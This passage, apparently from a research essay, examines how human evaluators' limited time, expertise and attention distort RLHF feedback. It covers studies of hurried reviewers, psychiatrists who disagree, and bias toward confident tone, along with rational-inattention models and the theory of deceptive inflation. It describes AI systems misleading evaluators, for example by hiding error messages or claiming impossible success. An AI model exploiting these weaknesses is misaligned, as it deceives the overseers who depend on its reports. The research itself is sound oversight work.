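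The missing text explains only part of the original pattern, in which reward rose while correctness fell, though Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to it. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy dropped to about chance, but the pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer the questions, but the older model or the order of answer and reasoning must have contributed to the rest.

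Wen's team told the critics that they had withheld the article from the reward model on purpose. They argued that a real evaluator with only a few minutes can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article is a realistic stand-in. This treats a lack of time as a lack of information, but the two can have different effects. A person with three minutes can search the article for a quotation and find that it isn't there, which a reward model without the article can't do however long it runs. The experiment therefore trained a model against a reward model that lacked the article, then tested it on people who had the article but little time. The human verdicts behind the task-specific reward model came from evaluators with no time limit.

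The human errors that Wen and colleagues measured are still informative. People given three minutes approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models trained on the reading task, and the critics did not repeat this part of the study. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF on hurried judgements would produce such models.

The programming experiment holds up better, since its reward did reflect how hurried evaluators judged programs. The reward correlated with their verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). But the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment after fixing these faults. They accept the general claim that optimising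 for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how much of that effect this experiment measured.

### More output for the same reviewers

Even without a set time limit, evaluators can run short of time because there is more to judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

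The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

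The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Throughout, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving more requests without comment.

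It is less clear that the verdicts got worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The people best placed to notice them also have less time to look.

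Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments, so reviewers were not simply approving AI-written code without scrutiny. Review coverage fell for all code. This trend comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets, and its review figures have no comparison group, so other changes in how the company worked may have contributed to the fall.

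Evidence from code review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share did not fall as AI tools spread. The rate for AI-written requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of request.

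Open-source projects seem to review code less strictly. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes by developers with little previous stake in the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members, even though newcomers know the code least.

These reviewers were protecting a product, but evaluators paid to compare AI agents' code changes for training data have the same problem. If agents write twice as much code and the number of evaluators does not double, evaluators have to spend less time on each change or skip some changes.

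### Why half an hour does not make an expert

More time may not make up for missing expertise, even when people can look things up. David Rein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four possible answers each. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they spent more than half an hour on the average question and could use the web freely.

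This is close to a direct test of the definition. The outsiders were capable, saw the same questions and took their time, so the gap is mostly due to training. But half an hour may not be the longest practical time, and some of the outsiders might have found the answer in a week. The question writers also tried to make the questions hard to answer with web searches. The 34% result is therefore evidence that such questions exist, but it doesn't measure how often evaluators meet them at work.

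Judging an answer can be easier than finding one, because the AI system usually supplies an explanation that the evaluator can follow up. The reading experiment shows that such an explanation can mislead the evaluator when it is written to persuade. Outsiders are also less and less likely to know more than the system they are judging. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA in the original study, and by late 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on its most carefully vetted questions.

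Even the experts missed about a third of the answers. Training in the field makes a correct judgment more likely, but developers who hire experts still have to deal with errors.

### When the experts disagree

Hiring experts raises another difficulty in fields where no answer key exists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together learning the rating scales and discussing practice examples. They then worked alone, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and gave every answer eight scores from 1 to 5.

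Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor.

| What the psychiatrists rated | Intraclass correlation, single rater |
|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
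| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled figure from 0.269 to 0.525, which is still only fair. They differed least over answers about attention deficit disorder and most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, which could be among the most harmful.

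These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it was in one respect. The correlation falls when the answers are all of similar quality, because the raters have less real variation to detect. On average, the psychiatrists' scores for an answer were only about half a point from their mean.

Much of the disagreement was also about how strictly to mark. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, which covers how clearly the model stated its own limits. Another, Rater A, gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and a rater who marks every answer down by the same amount would still choose the same winners. The psychiatrists didn't compare answers in pairs, so it is unknown how much they would have disagreed on comparisons.

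In interviews afterwards, the raters explained their standards. Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the model did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is principled, and that neither averaging nor further training sessions would resolve it.

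They are probably right about boundaries. Each psychiatrist might well keep their view after a day's reflection, in which case neither has made an error by their own considered judgement. The mistake is to assume that all evaluators share the same values. A reward model trained on the average of their scores would learn to predict a 3, which neither of them thinks is right. The developer could add a rule about disclaimers to the instructions, and the raters could probably apply it consistently, but then the developer would have settled the question instead of the experts.

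Disagreement about harm is different because it is partly about fact. Two psychiatrists who give different estimates of how likely an answer is to harm its reader can't both be right. One of the psychiatrists, Expert B, pointed out that raters have to imagine who will read the answer and may imagine different people. In Lang's model, they hold different beliefs about what the record leaves out. Neither more time nor more training would tell them who the user is. Clinicians find such predictions hard even with a patient in front of them. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

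Some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. Each rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are also a small sample of the profession.

The paper is inconsistent about what a high harm score means. Its methods section describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but its results treat high harm scores as a sign of more harm. Rater C averaged 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales. If high scores mean more harm, Rater C found the answers dangerous as well as poor, which is the consistent outlook that Jafari and colleagues describe. If 5 is the best score, Rater C thought the answers were almost harmless.

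### Proofs that anyone can read

Mathematics is a cleaner test of the two definitions because mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether a proof works, though they may take a long time to check it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. Anyone can read the manuscripts, and a complete proof sets out every step or cites where to find it, so missing observations are not the main obstacle to checking them.

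Most readers lack the expertise to check a mathematical manuscript. Someone without the training could spend a month on it and still not know whether the third line follows from the second. A mathematician from a distant field may be little better off than the non-experts in GPQA. A specialist in the right area may still lack the time, because checking a long argument line by line can take weeks.

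The limits also differ between one reader and a whole profession. If a specialist needed an average of two weeks per manuscript, an illustrative figure, 722 manuscripts would take one person about 28 years without a holiday. Many specialists could share the work, but perhaps only a handful are qualified to check any given result, and training more takes years. A developer who wants verdicts next month could give each specialist an hour per manuscript or turn to mathematicians from neighbouring fields. Either choice would produce plenty of comparisons, but many would only record which proof looked more convincing.

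## Evaluators with limited attention and reasoning capacity

A chess grandmaster can see every piece, knows the rules and may have plenty of time, but can still misjudge whether a sacrifice wins, because the answer depends on more lines of play than anyone can follow. An evaluator of AI systems can have the same problem with a long engineering plan whose parts all affect one another. Another evaluator might be able to work out the right answer but decide that it isn't worth the effort.

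Both have reached a capacity limit, meaning that a qualified person with all the facts and ample time still gets the verdict wrong. In the notation used earlier for time and expertise, a(T, k) stays low for every practical time T and level of training k. Higher stakes help to distinguish inability from unwillingness, since a large bonus for correct verdicts would make the unwilling evaluator look harder but would not help the grandmaster much. In practice the two overlap, because people give up sooner on problems they expect to be too hard.

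Clean evidence for this limit is scarce. Researchers have mostly tested crowdworkers, who may also have lacked time or expertise.

### Adding up the parts

Summaries make a good test because each step is easy. A summary counts as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary when most of its sentences are right. They took four collections in which each summary had one overall label, and had five language models judge every sentence separately. They then combined the sentence verdicts by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence fails, or the average, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 by the first method and 0.67 by the second.

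The average matched the overall labels better than the minimum did for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two. The differences are modest. With the most accurate model as judge, the average had a correlation with the labels of 0.24 on one collection, compared with 0.19 for the minimum, and 0.47 compared with 0.39 on HaluEval. Noisy judges could produce this pattern, since a single error can reduce the minimum to zero, but a hand check of 492 sentences found the judges' error rates too low to explain the result. The team also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

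This looks like a failure to combine judgements that people could make correctly one at a time. But the study did not observe the annotators at work, and some may have thought a mostly accurate summary deserved to pass. The four collections also began with different labelling schemes, which other researchers later reduced to yes or no. HaluEval deserves less weight than the others because it includes reference summaries from news sites, and some of its labels may record where a summary came from instead of what a reader decided.

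Long reports also tire evaluators. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), which is about checking research reports written by AI systems, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then got worse. The task can take hundreds of decisions. Second opinions helped less than the researchers had expected. Annotators even slightly outside their own field often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. The researchers concluded that expert annotation of such reports was no longer reliable, and built a way to measure its reliability.

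### Judging by tone

Evaluators who can't or won't check everything have to rely on other cues, and a confident tone takes no effort to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the three researchers marked a sample for comparison. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

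A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Good answers may sound more assertive, so this correlation doesn't show that tone caused the high ratings. The comparison with Hosking and colleagues' own marks is better evidence, although they acknowledge that those marks were not strictly unbiased.

Carelessness explains little of this. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different question, and crowdworkers rated it below the adjacent answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though an answer's accuracy doesn't depend on which question it appears under. A bad overall impression had affected a judgement that should have been independent of it.

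The models in that study are three years old, but a newer experiment found a similar effect of tone when participants had much less to read. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online participants a picture with a short moral scenario, and an AI model's explanation of why the behaviour was or wasn't acceptable. Most explanations contained a planted error, and the researchers randomly varied whether the wording was hedged, neutral or confident. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust in the system hardly changed with the tone.

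Those percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, because the detection rates for the three kinds of error average 58%. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. The kind of error mattered more than the tone:

| What the explanation contained | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A made-up detail | 66.3% |
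| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can notice a missing step only by working out what should be there, whereas a contradiction is present in the text. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common error in unaltered explanations written by six AI models.

Other studies have found that people rely on similar shortcuts. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) were more satisfied with in-depth answers that listed many references, even when those references were of questionable credibility. They also merged detailed scoring criteria into a few overall impressions. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether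 they would rely on it or look the answer up. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and participants in all five languages relied on confident openings often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong answers.

A puzzle experiment helps separate inattention from missing information. Participants in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) judged whether a worker had followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece. They accepted 78% of wrong moves when they had only generic messages from the worker to go on, and 36% when the messages were hedged. Participants who could see the board still accepted 30%, so missing information explains most, but not all, of the errors made with generic messages.

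### Do better reasoners give steadier feedback?

If reasoning capacity limits evaluators, those who reason better should give more stable and accurate feedback. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten participants. Each took a 20-question reasoning test, then judged whether GPT-4 had answered 25 further reasoning questions correctly, and later judged the same answers again. High scorers repeated their verdicts 92% of the time, and low scorers 45%. High scorers disagreed with the expert label on 8% of answers, and low scorers on 34%.

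The study is too weak to support much. Its sample of ten people is tiny, and the paper gives neither the size of the two groups nor the statistical test behind its claim of significance. One doctoral student in psychology wrote all the expert labels, yet the discussion of the results attributes the more reliable feedback to "legal experts", whom the description of the method never mentions. The verdicts were yes or no, so random answers would match on about half the repeated questions, and the low scorers were apparently less consistent than that. The selection test was also so similar to the task that the finding shows little more than that people who do well on reasoning questions do well on similar ones.

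There is better evidence that unstable judgements affect training data, whatever their cause. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF data sets tended to go in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers replaced a preference the annotators had just given with its opposite. People might behave this way because the question was too hard for them, because they didn't care, or because they had no opinion.

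### What attention costs

Economists have a theory of people who could find out more but choose not to. It is called rational inattention, and Christopher Sims set it out in a 2003 paper. A rationally inattentive evaluator decides how closely to look by maximising

expected payoff − κ × I

Here *I* is the mutual information between the facts and the evaluator's choice. It is zero if the choice does not depend on the facts, and it grows as the choice follows them more closely. The penalty per unit of information is κ (kappa).

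In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that this trade-off leads to a logit, the family of choice rules that includes the Bradley-Terry formula. Take one particular set of facts, and suppose the evaluator makes A slightly more likely and B slightly less likely in that case. The expected payoff rises by the difference between their payoffs, u(A) − u(B). But the choice now depends more on the facts, and the extra information costs

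κ × ( ln[P(A given the facts) / P(A)] − ln[P(B given the facts) / P(B)] )

where P(A) is how often the evaluator picks A across all the situations they might face. At the best level of attention, the gain equals the cost. Rearranging gives

ln[P(A given the facts) / P(B given the facts)] = ln[P(A) / P(B)] + (u(A) − u(B)) / κ

The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing A. The first term on the right is the evaluator's default leaning before they look at the case. The second is the payoff gap multiplied by 1/κ, which shrinks as information becomes harder to acquire.

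Suppose an evaluator earns 1 for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, and A and B are equally likely to be better, so the default is zero. The evaluator is then right 99% of the time if κ is 0.2, 73% if κ is 1, and 52% if κ is 10.

Suppose that the longer response is better nine times in ten, and κ is 1. The effort of reading then outweighs the benefit, so the best policy is to pick the longer response every time without reading either. (The logit formula applies only to an evaluator who looks at least a little, so it doesn't apply here.) This evaluator is perfectly rational and right 90% of the time, but a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn only to reward length.

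### A multiplier for every comparison

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, turns this theory into a model of the comparisons used in RLHF. For a comparison between A and B,

log odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

The true value gap Δ is the difference in value between A and B according to the evaluator's deliberative judgement. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 measures how strongly that gap affects the choice. The default η covers everything that sways the choice regardless of the gap, such as which response comes first on the screen. The standard formula is the special case in which η is always zero and β is the same for every comparison. In Xing's model, both β and η can vary between comparisons.

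Xing describes the equation as motivated by rational inattention, not derived from it. The derivation holds for one fixed set of facts, and averaging over many possible sets doesn't generally give an equation of the same form.

The multiplier β also combines effort, attention and skill, so it doesn't distinguish the grandmaster from the bored expert. Since β can't be negative, low attention alone can only weaken a preference for the better option. If evaluators prefer the worse option, the default η has to account for it. A confident tone that hides factual errors might both lower β and shift η towards the confident answer.

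### Close or hidden

As in the standard formula, only the product of the multiplier β and the gap affects the choice. If evaluators choose A over B 55% of the time and there is no default, the gap might be 0.2 with a β of 1, or 4 with a β of 0.05.

Two accurate summaries that differ only in phrasing might have a gap of 0.2, and they are hard to compare because they are so close. Two programs that look equally tidy might have a gap of 4 because one has a security hole, but the comparison is still hard if the hole is in a function that few evaluators read. A standard reward model scores both pairs 0.2 apart. This is harmless for the summaries, since either would do, but it greatly understates an important difference between the programs.

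Standard theory can also lead developers to spend money on the wrong comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice between two options is most informative about their difference in value when the odds are near even, so developers may collect more votes on such pairs. Xing shows that this result holds only if evaluators are paying attention. As β approaches zero, the votes approach coin tosses, which carry no information about value. He therefore recommends being suspicious of near-even splits on safety-related comparisons, where a hidden difference is most plausible.

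### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most evaluators choose correctly on every pair. Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. B and C might be two versions of the same program that differ in one line, so that people easily see which is better. A might solve the problem in a completely different way, which makes it hard to compare with either. The model sets the size of the log odds with a free parameter, here 0.4:

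| Pair | True gap | Multiplier | Log odds | Evaluators who choose the better one | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

If evaluators judge each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. It ranks B first, although A is the best response and most evaluators prefer A to B.

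This happens because the fitted scores have to reproduce each option's total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, for a total of 128, so B gets the higher score. B's large margin over C reflects how easy that comparison was, but the formula counts it toward B's quality.

The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If evaluators had compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would have ranked first, even with the same habits of attention. Collecting more votes in the original proportions would only confirm the wrong ranking.

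### When a single score can fit

Xing gives an exact test for whether any set of scores could reproduce the observed choices. The test is to add up the log odds around a loop, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. If each is a difference in scores, the sum must be zero, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the sum is zero around every loop of compared items, some set of scores fits perfectly, and it is unique up to a constant. In the example, the loop adds up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of scores can fit perfectly.

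An evaluator who gives every pair the same limited attention passes the test, since a common multiplier only rescales the values. Some serious biases pass too. If a confident tone adds the same amount to the appeal of any response, that bonus cancels around every loop just as real value does, and the reward model can fit the choices perfectly with the bonus built into its scores. A non-zero sum therefore shows a problem with the standard formula, but the scores can still be wrong when the sum is zero.

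### Three unknowns in one number

A developer could fit Xing's equation in place of the standard one, but would then have to estimate three quantities for each pair (a default, a multiplier and a value gap) from only one number, the pair's log odds.

Xing proves that this fails, because for any values and multipliers a developer proposes, some set of defaults makes them fit the choices exactly. In the three-response example, even the reversed values of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C fit. With every multiplier set to 1, they require defaults of 1.4 towards A over B, 2.4 towards A over C and 3 towards B over C.

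Ruling out defaults helps only a little. Any values that put each pair in the order the majority chose will still fit, given suitable multipliers. In the example, true values of 100, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0 if evaluators gave almost no attention to comparisons involving A. The developer therefore learns the order of the values but not the distances between them, which matter whenever a policy has to take risks.

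More votes, a larger neural network or a Bayesian prior can't show which explanation is correct, because the competing explanations predict exactly the same choices. A prior would favour one of them, but only because the developer had already favoured it. This is an example of the general difficulty of separating what people value from the mistakes they make. The developer needs either a justified restriction on how attention varies or evidence other than the choices themselves, such as how long people took to decide.

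### The price of inattention in labels

Even when a developer knows the multiplier and there is no default, low attention makes labels much less useful. Suppose two options differ in value by δ and the developer wants to know which is better, with a chance of error of at most α. Xing shows that the number of independent comparisons n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β² × δ²)

With a gap of 1, keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least 4 comparisons when β is 1, 324 when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01. A tenfold drop in attention therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

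The formula contains a square because random variation in a vote share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so a lead one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many votes to detect. At β = 0.1, evaluators choose the better option 52.5% of the time, so the developer has to detect a lead of 2.5 percentage points over an even split. The formula gives a minimum, and a simple majority vote at this β would need about 1,100 comparisons. If β is zero, there is no lead to detect, so no number of comparisons is enough.

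A related result covers the case where the developer chooses among many possible reward functions and can pick each new comparison based on earlier answers. The total information that reaches the labels limits success, and it again falls with the square of attention. Picking comparisons this way helps only if it finds ones that people can judge. On a pair where careful reading raises the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, one careful verdict gives roughly as much information as a hundred careless ones. If evaluators also have an unknown default towards the worse option, careless verdicts may never reveal the right answer, however many the developer collects.

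### Looking for loops in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for loops in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, with the 64 competing language models as the items. He dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Any set of log odds splits into a part that a set of scores could produce and a remaining cyclic part. In the real votes, the cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared size, weighted by the number of votes. Chance alone creates some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The simulated votes had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and the excess in the real votes was statistically significant (p = 0.008). The evidence is only for an overall excess, since no single loop of three models stood out.

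The effect is small. A yes-or-no vote can carry at most one bit, and the best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, or only about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The effect also depends on how ties are treated. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, the p-value rises to 0.06, and if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes, the excess is no longer significant. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal with uninformative votes. That may be so, but ties probably also include many of the comparisons that people couldn't judge, so it is awkward to leave them out of a test of limited attention.

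Even a solid excess would not show that inattention caused it. Each pair of models pools about 200 votes from different people on different prompts, and Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that pooling can create cycles even when voters are attentive. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every voter is consistent and fully attentive, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The log odds around the loop add up to about 2.1, and no single set of scores can fit them.

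Prompts can have the same effect, since one model may win on programming questions and another on stories, and the mix of questions may differ between pairs of models. Xing acknowledges this problem and says the result is consistent with limited attention but could have other explanations. A better test would have the same people judge the same pairs of responses twice, once casually and once with a strong reason to look closely. If limited attention is the cause, some of the near-even splits should become clear majorities the second time, while those caused by differences in taste should remain.

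## When a limited evaluator can be modelled as one with a partial view

Suppose an evaluator with ten minutes misses an error message from a failed installation, either because the agent deleted it or because it is deep in a long log. In both cases they believe the installation worked and prefer the log to an honest report of failure. A developer who sees only the evaluator's choices can't tell the two cases apart. If the effects on training are also the same, the theory of partial observability might cover evaluators who lack time, expertise or reasoning capacity as well as those who see only part of what happened.

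*When Your AIs Deceive You* leans towards modelling limited evaluators as having a partial view, but doesn't argue for it. Its introduction cites the time needed to evaluate everything a model does as a reason to expect that evaluators will usually have a partial view. It also counts the experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence for deceptive inflation, although the evaluators in the reading task lacked time rather than information.

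### The argument

The case for treating all the limits alike has three premises:

1. After looking at the material, the evaluator has some belief about what the AI system did and how good the result is.
2. The evaluator judges what they believe by their own values.
3. The learner treats the result as a judgement of the behaviour itself.

If a working program is worth 1 and a broken one is worth 0, an evaluator who thinks a broken program is 80% likely to work will score it 0.8, and the reward model will learn that score. The evaluator may have been unable to see the faulty file, had no time to open it, or opened it and not understood it. The score is the same in each case because it depends only on the evaluator's belief and the values of working and broken programs.

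The premise about the learner is the safest, since the standard choice formula has no term for beliefs. The other two premises are claims about people. Someone who always picks the longer answer may never have thought about whether it is accurate, but it is still fair to describe them as believing that longer answers tend to be better, and they may even be right. It is much less plausible that someone who always picks the answer on the left is applying their values to a belief.

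### What the subtraction needs

Part of the theory holds even if its premises about people are wrong. Suppose H(s) is the value the evaluator ends up assigning to behaviour s, for whatever reason. The overestimation and underestimation errors depend only on H(s) and the true return G(s), not on a record, a belief or a missing fact. Theorem 4.5 showed that RLHF under partial observability must produce deceptive inflation or overjustification. The subtraction behind it uses only these two errors and their averages, so it works for any fixed H.

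Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one with the highest average judged return gives

rise in average overestimation + fall in average underestimation = true return lost + judged return gained

If each policy is best by only one of the two standards, both terms on the right are positive, and the theorem's conclusion follows as before.

The equation also says something about size, since the two errors together must shift by at least as much as the true return that training lost. A similar argument gives an upper limit:

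true return lost ≤ average underestimation of the optimal policy + average overestimation of the chosen policy

The chosen policy looks at least as good to the evaluator as the optimal policy does. It can therefore be worse than the optimal policy by at most the amount the evaluator underestimates the optimal policy plus the amount they overestimate the chosen one. Errors about behaviour that neither policy produces don't affect this limit, even if they are large. However, a developer rarely knows what the optimal policy would do, and so can rarely measure how much evaluators would underestimate it.

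An evaluator's errors in rating a policy don't show whether that policy is optimal. The appendix of *When Your AIs Deceive You* includes an optimal policy that the evaluator overrates and a suboptimal one that the evaluator underrates. An evaluator who overrates every piece of work by exactly 2 points makes large errors but still ranks everything correctly.

The paper's example of overjustification involves a shortage of time. A doctoral student meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan, or spend the whole hour on the details. The longer account gives the adviser a more accurate picture of the work but leaves no time for planning. The adviser may understand everything the student says and still reward the longer account, even though it is the wrong use of the hour.

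### One stable value for each behaviour

The subtraction works only if H(s) is the same number every time the evaluator sees the behaviour, but people's judgements often vary.

Suppose an evaluator catches the flaw in a false proof half the time. They score the proof 1 when they catch the flaw and 3 when they miss it, so the average is 2. When they compare it with a proof they always score 2, they prefer the false proof half the time, and the choice formula also gives it a value of 2. When they compare it with a proof they always score 0, they prefer the false proof 84% of the time at β = 1, which converts to a value of about 1.7. No single score fits both results. The theory of partial observability avoids this problem by assuming that each trajectory always leaves the same record, but the same person can catch a flaw in that record on one reading and miss it on another.

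The judged value can also depend on the alternative. A flaw that nobody notices in one proof may become obvious beside another proof that handles the same step properly. Uneven attention causes a similar problem because it makes some pairs much easier to compare than others. Judgements can also change during training. If evaluators learn to spot a misleading pattern in the model's outputs halfway through, the early and late comparisons reflect two different judged returns, and the final policy may be optimal for neither.

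A developer can always fit one score per behaviour, as a trained reward model does. Setting H equal to the reward model's score makes the subtraction valid again. But the errors are then in a neural network, and perhaps no person ever held the false belief that the term "deceptive inflation" suggests. I think the general result should be read this way. It covers almost any flawed target, but doesn't explain where the flaw came from or how to remove it.

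### Beliefs about features

To recover the evaluator's values, the developer has to know what the evaluator believed. The earlier model represents these beliefs as probabilities over complete trajectories, which is awkward when the evaluator has seen the whole trajectory. Someone who has read every line of a proof knows which proof they read, but may still be wrong about whether one of its steps is valid. The model's matrix of beliefs could represent this mistake only by treating the reader as if they believed they had seen a different proof.

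Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features instead. A feature is a property of the AI system's behaviour that can matter to the evaluator, such as whether a proof is correct or how clear it is. The ontology, written λ, assigns each behaviour the strength with which each feature is actually present. The evaluator's values are a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the true return is the weighted sum:

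G(s) = w₁ × λ₁(s) + w₂ × λ₂(s) + …

The evaluator's feature belief, written ε, gives the strengths they take the features to have after looking at some material x. Their judged return uses the same weights:

judged return of x = w₁ × ε₁(x) + w₂ × ε₂(x) + …

The second premise of the general argument is now an equation. The evaluator's values are the same in both lines, so the whole error comes from the difference between λ and ε.

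Lang and Forré separate three limits that make human feedback hard to use. Evaluators may lack access to what happened. They may have access but lack the capacity to compute the features, as when someone reads a program and can't tell whether it is secure. They also lack explicit access to their own values, so they can't write down the weights. Shortages of time, expertise and reasoning ability all fall under the second limit. The model represents the first two limits as a wrong or uncertain ε. The third is why the developer has to infer the weights from judgements, but it doesn't distort those judgements.

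A feature belief can therefore be wrong even when the evaluator observes everything, and it can also describe something impossible. For example, a false conjecture has no correct proof, but a reader can still believe that the proof in front of them is clear and correct. When beliefs are probabilities over possible trajectories, the judged return is an average of returns that the AI system could really earn, so it never exceeds the highest of them. With feature beliefs it can, so an AI system that claims to have done the impossible can score higher than it would with any honest alternative.

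The earlier model is the special case in which each state of the world is a feature, and the feature's strength is how often the trajectory visits that state. The weights are the rewards for each state, and the feature belief is the number of visits the evaluator expects, given the record. Lang and Forré also show in their appendices that comparisons can provide the feedback for this model, and that standard RLHF learns the judged return, as it did under partial observability.

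### Grading proofs

A small example with illustrative numbers shows what the developer can learn. An evaluator values correctness at 2 and clarity at 1, and each is either present or absent. They can see every line of every proof but can't check the mathematics, so they assume that clear proofs are correct and unclear ones false:

| Proof | What the evaluator believes | True return | Judged return |
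|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | Clear and correct | 3 | 3 |
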